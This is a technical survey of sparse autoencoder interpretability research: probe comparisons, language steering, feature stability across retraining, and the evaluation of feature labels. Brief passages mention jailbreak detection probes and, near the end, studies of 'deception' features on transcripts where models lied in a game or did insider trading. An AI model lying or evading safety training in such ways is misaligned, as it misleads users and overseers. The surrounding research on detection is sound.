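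Smith and colleagues found a similar result on harmful requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and tested them on others. The data also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. Linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. These worked on similar prompts but were distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

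Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects that such tests don't measure how well an SAE decomposes activations. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not make a sparse classifier generalise better, because the human category in the dataset may not be one of them. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that a dictionary of true features might give only a mild advantage. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. The probe trained on reconstructions partly supports this reply. It also performed worse, even though it could use every direction in the reconstruction, so its deficit can't come from being restricted to a few features.

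### The language-control benchmark

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares methods for making a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the intended language and the relevance of the answers. A method that nearly always produces the right language (0.95) but mostly irrelevant answers (0.27) would score about 42 out of 100. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

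| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Average difference between languages, full activations | 84.5 |
| Changing neurons associated with a language | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English to use the language | 67.7 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Average difference between languages, SAE features | 42.3 |

The SAE version keeps e, so general reconstruction damage doesn't explain its low score. But the direction it uses may still lack something. Averaging h = b + Dz + e over texts in each language and subtracting one average from the other gives

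Δh = DΔz + Δe

The plain method adds a vector along Δh, and the SAE method adds one along DΔz. When both methods use the same layer and texts, Δh and DΔz differ only by Δe, the difference between the average errors in the two languages. If Δe is small, the methods should work about equally well when the added vectors have the same length. If Δe is large, the dictionary misses much of the difference between the languages.

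We can't tell from the published comparison which of these explanations is right, because the two pipelines also differed in other ways. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the plain method used layer 20 and the SAE method layer 25, and that SAEs were not available for every layer. Both used a strength of 5, but the plain method adds a vector of length 5 to the activation, while the SAE method adds a vector of length 5 to the list of coefficients, which D may turn into a longer or shorter change to the activation.

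The gap also varied between languages. For Chinese, the plain method scored 97.6 and the SAE method 85.4, but for Japanese the scores were 84.6 and 10.0. The dictionary may cover Chinese better than Japanese, or the chosen layer and strength may suit Chinese better. Running both methods at layer 25 with changes of equal length, and measuring Δe for each language, would show how much of the gap comes from the dictionary.

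### Dictionaries as discovery tools

In all these comparisons, the researcher already has a property in mind, which favours methods trained for that property. Lindsey and colleagues defend dictionaries mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, which probes and interventions can then test. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", a graph of Gemma-2-2B showed features for Texas followed by features for saying "Austin", as well as direct routes from Dallas to the answer. A researcher who had trained a probe for Texas might have found the intermediate step but would not have known to look for the direct routes.

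SAE features have also revealed faults in data. Using them, Smith and colleagues noticed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed the differences before comparing probes. This correction helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on the final full stop, and then noticed that AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They later found the same difference by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and inspecting where it responded most strongly.

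In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature revealed many wrong labels. On the mislabelled sentences, it agreed with a majority vote of three language models far more often than logistic regression did. But on all sentences, the two methods were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. A classifier that often contradicts the labels will score well on sentences chosen because their labels are wrong.

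Marks sees a further use in cases where no data separates a wanted concept from an unwanted one. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies, and gender and profession coincide in the training data. An ordinary probe cannot learn to tell the two apart, but a researcher could read the labels of the features the classifier uses and remove the gender features. Marks and colleagues did this in earlier work. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, so the method still needs a harder test.

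A fair comparison of discovery methods would give each the same prompts and the same amount of researchers' time, then count how many of the resulting hypotheses hold up in tests on new prompts. It should include methods that use only the model's outputs or training data, and count the computing time needed to train the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 GPU takes roughly 210 hours for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model.

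## Retraining a sparse dictionary: why the features change

A feature that leads a researcher to a good hypothesis may be missing from the next dictionary trained on the same activations. Training starts from random numbers, so changing the random seed can change the features. Changing the dictionary size or the method of keeping the coefficients sparse can also change them. Before calling a feature part of the model, a researcher therefore needs to know whether it would reappear in another dictionary.

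### Matching features by direction

Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and the decoder vector, a column of D, is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. To compare two dictionaries, researchers usually calculate the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors. They then pair each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, or find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Both rules tend to give almost the same pairs. A pair counts as a match if its similarity reaches a threshold, typically 0.7.

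Suppose four features have best similarities of 0.98, 0.80, 0.72 and 0.50. The average is 0.75, and 75% of the features match at a threshold of 0.7, but only 25% match at 0.9. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that high consistency is achievable and report a score of 0.80 for one type of dictionary. Their score is an average correlation, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the features match.

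A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But the directions are still 46 degrees apart. Even if one is scaled to match the other as closely as possible, the remaining difference has 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the other's squared length.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features can replace each other in vision encoders, which turn images into vectors. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. A simple rule predicted nearly all the outcomes, but it required similar encoder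 vectors and a decoder similarity of at least 0.96, so a cutoff of 0.7 is much too lenient by this standard.

Two features can also point the same way but respond to different inputs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on Pythia-70m. For features that recurred in all three of their dictionaries, the coefficients of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Matches at 0.7 therefore usually respond to the same text in this model, but this is a weaker result than showing that removing either feature has the same effect.

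### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features each for one MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their features, and two smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

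Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a clear label does not guarantee that a feature will reappear in another dictionary. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to the feature it was paired with in another dictionary was only 0.10.

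These figures depend on the type of dictionary. Paulo and Belrose used TopK dictionaries, which keep only the k largest coefficients, and found more overlap with a penalty on coefficient size instead. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, made a similar comparison on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features per dictionary. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%, judging reappearance only by decoder similarity.

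| Type of dictionary | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on coefficient size | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several values of k at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

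The most stable dictionary also reconstructs worst. Stability also depends on the number of active features, k. Increasing k from 32 to 80 in the TopK dictionaries raised the variance explained from 86.2% to 90.2% but lowered the share of stable features from 61.9% to 49.9%. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, about 64% of features recurred in all three dictionaries at k = 64 and only 3% at k = 256, although most features at k = 256 were hardly ever active.

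More training data makes the features more stable, up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs on Gemma-2-2B with a run on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matched features rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction in the smaller runs was already close to that of the full run, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the features would recur.

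### Larger dictionaries find more and combine more

A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For instance, one feature for text in a computer encoding became separate features for its letters and digits. If features only split, a small dictionary would give a coarse but complete description. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching.

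The researcher takes one feature from the larger dictionary, adds its contribution to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, and measures the error again. If the error falls, the feature supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary was probably already reconstructing the same thing. Suppose an activation contains a concept in amount 1 and each dictionary reconstructs 0.9 of it. Adding the larger dictionary's feature gives 1.8 and raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.64. In that case, the researcher has to swap the related features instead of adding one.

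Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. On tokens where one of these, a feature for the phrase "make sure", was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, so it was incomplete. The researchers used a similarity threshold to separate new features from overlapping ones. They set it at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B because adding features stopped helping at different similarities in the two models.

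A larger dictionary is more complete, but its features are not necessarily simpler. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have one feature for every combination and describe each object with a single feature. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, although they contain no new information. The same penalty also causes feature absorption.

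Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first. The second dictionary had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the parts also resembled features from an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

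The second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so those parts don't fully account for the Einstein direction. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may be in the unexplained 45%. A direction can also be described as a sum even if the model never computes the parts separately. Still, the experiment shows that many features in the large dictionary can be divided further.

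Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal a model's basic units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be divided. The features change with the training seed, which is evidence against uniqueness, and stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. Increasing the size to fix this produces more features that are combinations of simpler ones, and so are not atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a size to suit the task, although they studied only two models and no dictionaries with millions of features.

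### Unstable features in a recurring subspace

When a feature does not reappear after retraining, the new dictionary may have missed the information or may have divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues studied this using 96 TopK dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2. Most features recurred in either nearly all of the runs or almost none.

Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison used more unstable features because they are active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. At those rates, the unstable group still accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations, so rarity doesn't explain its smaller effect. According to the features' descriptions, many unstable ones responded to fragments such as "Tor" at the start of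 a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

Although the unstable features rarely recurred individually, the subspace they spanned was similar in every run. A plane shows how this can happen. Take the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second pair that is rotated by 45 degrees, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The activation (3, 1) is

3 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1)

in the first pair and

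2.83 · (1, 1)/√2 + 1.41 · (1, −1)/√2

in the second. Both pairs reconstruct it perfectly with two positive coefficients. If most activations in the plane look like this, training has little reason to prefer one pair, and the seed may decide. If many activations lie along (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone, the first pair is sparser and should win. The example also exposes a weakness of the usual threshold. The similarity between (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 is 0.707, so at a threshold of 0.7 these two different pairs would count as the same features.

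Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 returned in nearly every run, while the learned features in the plane returned about 25% of the time. They acknowledge that this shows a possible cause of instability but doesn't prove that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

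The subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many directions the features spread over, was 59% to 65% of the maximum, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. For stable features it was about 80%. A random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain 65% of any direction's squared length on average, so saying that some information lies in this region is not very specific. Claims about small subspaces, such as one for days of the week, would be more informative and need their own tests.

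### Features that always occur together

Better training cannot separate two features that always occur together. Suppose every training text that mentions a company also mentions its founder, and the model adds direction a for the company and direction b for the founder in equal amounts. The activations contain only multiples of a + b. A dictionary with one feature along a + b reconstructs them perfectly, and so does one with separate features for a and b. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature even if the model stores two concepts. Only texts that mention one without the other, or a different kind of evidence, could show that there are two.

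A partial overlap causes a milder problem. If a specific concept b never occurs without a general concept a, the same activation has several descriptions, such as

2a + b = 3a + (b − a)

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) point out in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the features are active on the same texts in both descriptions, but the direction for the specific concept changes. A claim about when that feature is active can therefore hold in both descriptions even if a claim about its direction does not.

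A feature can mix concepts that are only partly correlated. In a toy model from *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), where two of five concepts were active on average, a dictionary that allowed only 1.8 active features blended concepts when they were correlated but not when the correlation was zero. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes similar blending in dictionaries with too few features, because the squared error is lower when one feature partly covers two concepts than when it covers one perfectly. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) guarantees that its training method will recover the concepts, but only if they occur together rarely enough.

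Dictionaries trained from different seeds may all learn these blends of the model's own units, because the blends reduce the training loss. Retraining can show that a feature depends on the seed, but a feature that appears in every run may still be a blend.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues defend the idea that such units exist. They assume that every activation is a sum, with positive coefficients, of at most K atomic features from a much larger list of M. They also assume that the features' directions are distinct enough for the activation to determine which features produced it. They prove that if the inputs cover every combination of K features richly enough, no other dictionary describes all activations exactly with fewer features per input. Any exact dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2K on some inputs.

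The condition on combinations is hard to meet, because a list of 1,000 features with three active at a time has about 166 million combinations. Peng and colleagues therefore also prove a result for dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct. These dictionaries recover the most common atomic features if the number of active features suits the data and no concept always accompanies another. Larger dictionaries recover more of the list. With some adjustments, the result also holds when specific concepts imply general ones.

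The theory predicts that common features persist as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, the median share was 1%.

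This result is compatible with the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B. There are about 3,000 persistent directions, only 2% of the largest dictionary, and they tend to be the common ones. Most features in a dictionary that size are rarer and may depend much more on the seed.

The theory also offers a different explanation of splitting. A feature for words starting with "a" became less complete as the dictionary grew, because features for "ab", "ap" and similar beginnings took over many of its cases. The general feature returned in still larger dictionaries. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, this loss disappeared, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features had caused it. Such a limit may explain some of what Leask and colleagues found, because their dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 98,304 features while the average number of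 active features stayed between 42 and 44. Peng and colleagues instead raised the limit, k, from 32 to 128.

However, stability in GPT-2 fell steadily as Gerasimov and colleagues raised k, the number of features allowed to be active. Researchers don't know the right k for an ordinary language model. Peng and colleagues have yet to test the theory on the residual stream, which may be harder to describe than embedding models.

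Training may also fail to find the right dictionary when one exists. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran 200 fits on artificial data with known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the true features. The typical learned feature had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true one, and about ten times too many features were active. In the mathematical analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, more data leads to the same features only if the best dictionary is unique and training finds it.

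### Making dictionaries more stable

Nested training, which Matryoshka SAEs use to preserve general features, also leaves fewer equally good solutions. The HierarchicalTopK dictionaries in the table above nest several values of k instead of several dictionary sizes. This raised the stable share from 52% to 72% but lowered the variance explained by 1.6 percentage points, a reasonable trade-off for a researcher who wants to interpret individual features.

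Archetypal dictionaries restrict each direction to a weighted average of reference points, usually the centres of clusters of real activations. If two runs use the same reference points, some of their agreement comes from that choice. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the reported stability to the initialisation and to how researchers measured stability. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal dictionaries on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

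Pooling trains dictionaries from several seeds and keeps the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. It scored slightly better on automatic descriptions (0.850 compared with 0.818) and slightly worse on two tests of targeted removal. Some features became less reproducible during the further training, so unstable directions seem to help somewhat with reconstruction. Pooling also multiplies the compute needed for training and cannot separate a mixture that appears in every dictionary.

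### Deciding what to claim

A researcher who finds a feature for "a name that has already occurred" in GPT-2 should first train several more dictionaries with the same settings and look for a match in each, reporting the similarity as well as whether it passes 0.7. Five matches in five runs are encouraging, but a feature that recurs in only 55% of runs would still match in all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The researcher should then check that the matches are active on the same tokens and that removing each one, while keeping the reconstruction error, has a similar effect on the model.

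If no single feature in the new dictionary matches an old one, several new features may together cover the same subspace. To test this, a researcher can remove the subspace spanned by the related features in each dictionary and compare the effects with those of removing random subspaces of the same dimension.

| Result after retraining | Claim that survives |
|---|---|
| The feature returns in nearly every run, on the same tokens and with the same effect | The feature is reproducible for this model, layer and type of dictionary, though it may still be a mixture |
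| Individual features change, but a small subspace and its effect return | The model carries the information in that subspace; the choice of directions within it is arbitrary |
| Neither returns | The feature belongs to one dictionary, although its direction may still have a measurable effect in the model |

Many researchers work with a published dictionary and lack the resources to train others. Lim and colleagues offer them a check that needs only one dictionary. It uses six statistics, such as how strongly each feature responds when active, to predict which features would recur. On Pythia-70m, it achieved an AUROC of 0.87. The most predictive statistic was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur, though the team had expected the opposite. On GPT-2 small, the same check achieved an AUROC of 0.77 when the researchers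 rescaled the statistics for the new model, and 0.41, worse than chance, when they did not.

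## Naming a feature: when the label claims more than the test

The usual tests of a feature's label support only the claim that it helps predict which texts activate the feature. Readers easily take a label such as "plural nouns" or "deception" as a stronger claim about what the model knows or does.

### How automated labelling works

Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually automate the labelling. They run the model on a large collection of text and save the passages on which each feature is most active. A language model, the explainer, reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature. The label's score is the share of these predictions that are correct. In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with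 some words marked and predicts whether those words activated the feature.

A label based only on the passages that activate a feature most can be too narrow. Suppose a feature responds strongly to contract law and weakly to any formal writing. Its top passages will all be about contracts, so the explainer will probably label it "contract law". Sampling passages from every level of activation would show the weaker responses to other formal writing.

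The explainer is also given only passages that activate the feature, so it has no examples showing where the pattern stops. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" whose label was just "belt". The scorer may miss this mistake if it compares activating passages with random ones, because random passages rarely mention belts. Including passages about leather belts would show that the label is too broad.

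### A rare concept and a balanced test

Suppose a concept occurs on 1% of 100,000 tokens, and a feature named after it is active on 90% of the tokens with the concept and 2% of the rest.

| Tokens | Number | Feature active on |
|---|---|---|
| With the concept | 1,000 | 900 |
| Without the concept | 99,000 | 1,980 |

The feature is active on 2,880 tokens, and only 900 of them (31%) fit the label. On a test set with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it would be active on 900 tokens with the concept and 20 without it, so 98% of its activations would fit. The percentage is higher only because the test set contains far fewer tokens without the concept than ordinary text does.

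Many labelling studies balance the test differently. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the scorer 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that do not. This test would reveal the problem with the tokens above if the activating passages were a random sample of all activations. A scorer that recognised the concept perfectly would find it in only 31% of those passages, so its accuracy would be about 66%. But if the sample contained only the strongest activations, and the concept caused most of those, the accuracy could be close to 100%. Researchers should report what share of a feature's activations on ordinary text fits the label, and how they chose the test passages.

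### Measuring different kinds of misfit

Puri and colleagues use several scores because a label can fail in more than one way. For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activation on these with its activation on random texts. If P is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly, then

clarity = |2P − 1|

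A share of 0.9 gives a clarity of 0.8, and a share of 0.5, which is chance, gives 0. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts that a model has rated as clearly containing or clearly lacking the concept. Purity uses these ratings to measure how consistently the most strongly activating texts contain the concept. A feature that activates on both French text and recipes could have high clarity but low purity under the label "French text".

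The team scored 1,000 features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries from the public Gemma Scope collection. They compared the labels on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, with labels they generated using a better prompt and cleaner text.

| Labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
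| New | 16,384 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,536 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| New | 65,536 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The better labels raised every score without any change to the features, so a low score may result from a poor label. Labels fit the larger dictionary's features less well, perhaps because those features respond to finer distinctions that the explainer misses. The rating model, GPT-4o mini, also introduced errors into the scores. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of texts without the concept but only 79% of texts that clearly contained it.

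### One label for many features

A label can describe a feature correctly and still fail to distinguish it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features at 18 places in the two models. The annotators' notes recorded differences between these features that the label omits, such as being active mainly in algebra or in several languages.

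Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits of information (log₂ 722). The labels provide 6.65 bits on average. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to a choice among about seven features (2^2.85). An ordinary label score cannot measure this uncertainty, because two features with the same label that are active on the same test passages get the same score.

McCann proposes a stricter test but does not run it. For each feature, the researcher would find others that are active on similar texts and, for each pair, collect passages that activate only one of the two. A scorer would then use the label to decide which passages activate the original feature. If a label such as "plural nouns" describes both features equally well, the scorer would be right about half the time.

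The 82.1% figure probably overstates the problem for an average dictionary. Many of the labels concern singular and plural forms, so the collection seems to contain unusually many related features. The analysis also counts features from different layers and models as sharing a label, which causes no confusion if a paper gives each feature's location. However, it treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, which could lower the figure. McCann expects automated labels to overlap more than human ones, but has not tested this.

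### Bad labels and bad features

A low label score can mean that the explainer missed a pattern or that there is no pattern to find. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help people tell these cases apart and applied it to 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. Three language models labelled each feature, and three tests scored every label. Experts then sorted the features into five groups: well explained, missed wording pattern, missed context, no common pattern ("noisy"), and a concept divided arbitrarily between two features. In one example of the last group, a feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which another feature covered. Each feature's label looked accurate by itself, and an expert noticed the exception only by comparing the two.

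Three experts each spent about two hours and gave 85 to 106 features a final diagnosis by hand. A classifier trained on each expert's judgements diagnosed the rest. Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% were noisy.

These shares are rough, because the classifiers supplied more than 99% of the diagnoses. Kim and colleagues rechecked 233 features and compared the new diagnoses with those of the experts and the classifiers. They used macro-F1, which gives each type of diagnosis equal weight and is 1 for perfect agreement. The experts scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers scored 0.23 to 0.29. Many of the 233 features were borderline cases, so the classifiers may do better on the whole dictionary. The new diagnoses were also one author's judgement, made with the help of a language model, so they are not a ground truth.

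For comparison, the team replaced the experts with fixed rules based on the scores. The rules classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. However, the default threshold for a good explanation was an average score of 0.35, which is below the 0.5 expected by chance on each of the three tests. A stricter threshold would probably have passed fewer noisy features. These rules are therefore a poor substitute for inspection, but other uses of the scores may not be.

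### What activates a feature and what it does

The experts judged features by the texts that activate them, so a feature they called noisy might still have a clear effect on the output. A feature's triggers and its effects are different properties and may need different labels. In the collection McCann analysed, some features are labelled by trigger, such as "plural subjects", and others by effect, such as "promotes plural verbs". One feature could fit both labels if it were active on "keys" and raised the score of "are". Predicting when the feature is active tests only the first label, and testing the second requires changing the feature's activation.

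Puri and colleagues test the effect by setting a feature to several multiples of its highest natural coefficient while the model continues random texts. Another model counts how many continuations contain the labelled concept. Their score is

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the largest share at any strength. If R₀ is 10% and R_max is 28%, the score is 0.18/0.90 = 0.2. This score is different from the faithfulness of a circuit.

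Labels written from activating texts scored 0.21 in one comparison, and the same labels scored 0.17 in another. Labels based on the words that a feature's direction promotes scored 0.29, but their clarity was only 0.38, compared with 0.57 for the new activation-based labels. Even these modest effects may be overstated, because the score uses whichever activation strength works best, even if it is unnatural, and the test does not check whether the text still makes sense. The measure also misses features that suppress a concept.

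Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to label a feature without seeing any texts that activate it. They add the feature's direction to the model's activations, and the model describes it. On a broad sample of unseen features with high-quality labels, the best version agreed with the existing label 56% of the time. But both the training labels and the reference labels were derived from activating texts. Agreement shows that the direction contains enough information to reproduce such a label, but not whether the label describes the feature's effect.

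### Random models and random dictionaries

A good label score might reflect patterns in the text instead of anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on the original models and on copies with random weights, then labelled and scored 100 features from each dictionary. The scores were similar in many settings. They overlapped on the largest model, but the randomised versions scored lower on the smallest models.

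A random network can produce features with accurate labels because it still gives the same word a similar activation each time it occurs. A dictionary can learn a feature for "dog" from these activations, and "dog" is then the correct label. In an experiment that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the label scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens, while features in randomised models tended to respond to one or a few. The experiment therefore shows that a high average label score does not establish that features represent learned concepts. It does not show that the labels are wrong or that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing learned.

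Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and restricted parts of the dictionary. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for labels from an ordinary dictionary.

This version is less random than it sounds. Suppose a feature starts along direction s, and a useful concept lies along a perpendicular direction t. Training can move the feature to 0.8s + 0.6t, which still meets the restriction but has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in this model. Training could also freely adjust the encoder, which determines when each feature is active and therefore what an activation-based label describes.

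When the researchers fixed the encoder vectors at random values, the labels were much worse, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The label score evidently depends on what the encoder learns. But since that many features can pass 0.7 with random encoder vectors, such a score is weak evidence that training produced a particular feature.

The size of the dictionary is also a problem when researchers search for a feature that matches a concept chosen in advance. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other texts. At one setting, the best features from an ordinary dictionary had an average accuracy of 0.70, and those from the dictionary with random encoder vectors reached 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Among 73,728 features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe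 their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Names such as "deception" and "reasoning"

Readers may assume that a feature with a safety-related name tracks the model's own behaviour. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined Gemma Scope features on transcripts of a game in which models lied and on selected examples of insider trading. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the deceptive examples. Only one of the expected features, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

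These results are evidence against using the deception features as lie detectors, but the labels may still describe the texts correctly. A story about betrayal contains words and situations that a plain false statement lacks. The secrecy feature may likewise respond to the theme of the game. To call it a lie feature, a researcher would have to show that it is less active when players in the same game tell the truth.

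The word "deception" also raises a problem of definition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether existing test cases involve strategic deception or another kind of misleading behaviour. A feature that was active on every false answer in a game would support the name "false answers in this game". Calling it a "deception" feature would require further tests showing that it tracks an intention to deceive.

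Researchers often identify "reasoning" features by comparing worked solutions with other text and choosing the features whose activity differs most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to falsify the interpretation that these features capture reasoning. They selected the top 100 features in this way for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words, such as three single words or one three-word phrase, into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded.

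For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples. It produced texts that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and it reworded the solutions that had activated the feature most until the activation fell. No feature met all three of the team's criteria: being more active on reasoning, staying inactive when only the typical words are present, and staying active when the wording changes.

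Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty favours such cues. Suppose reasoning text contains a fixed cue in amount 1 and variation in content spread over 100 directions, each with a typical amount of 0.1. If the penalty shrinks every coefficient by 0.2, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8, while about 95% of the other coefficients become zero. The dictionary then represents the cue clearly but captures almost none of the other variation. This simplified model assumes a dictionary that contains all the right directions, and the team presents it as motivation for the experiments.

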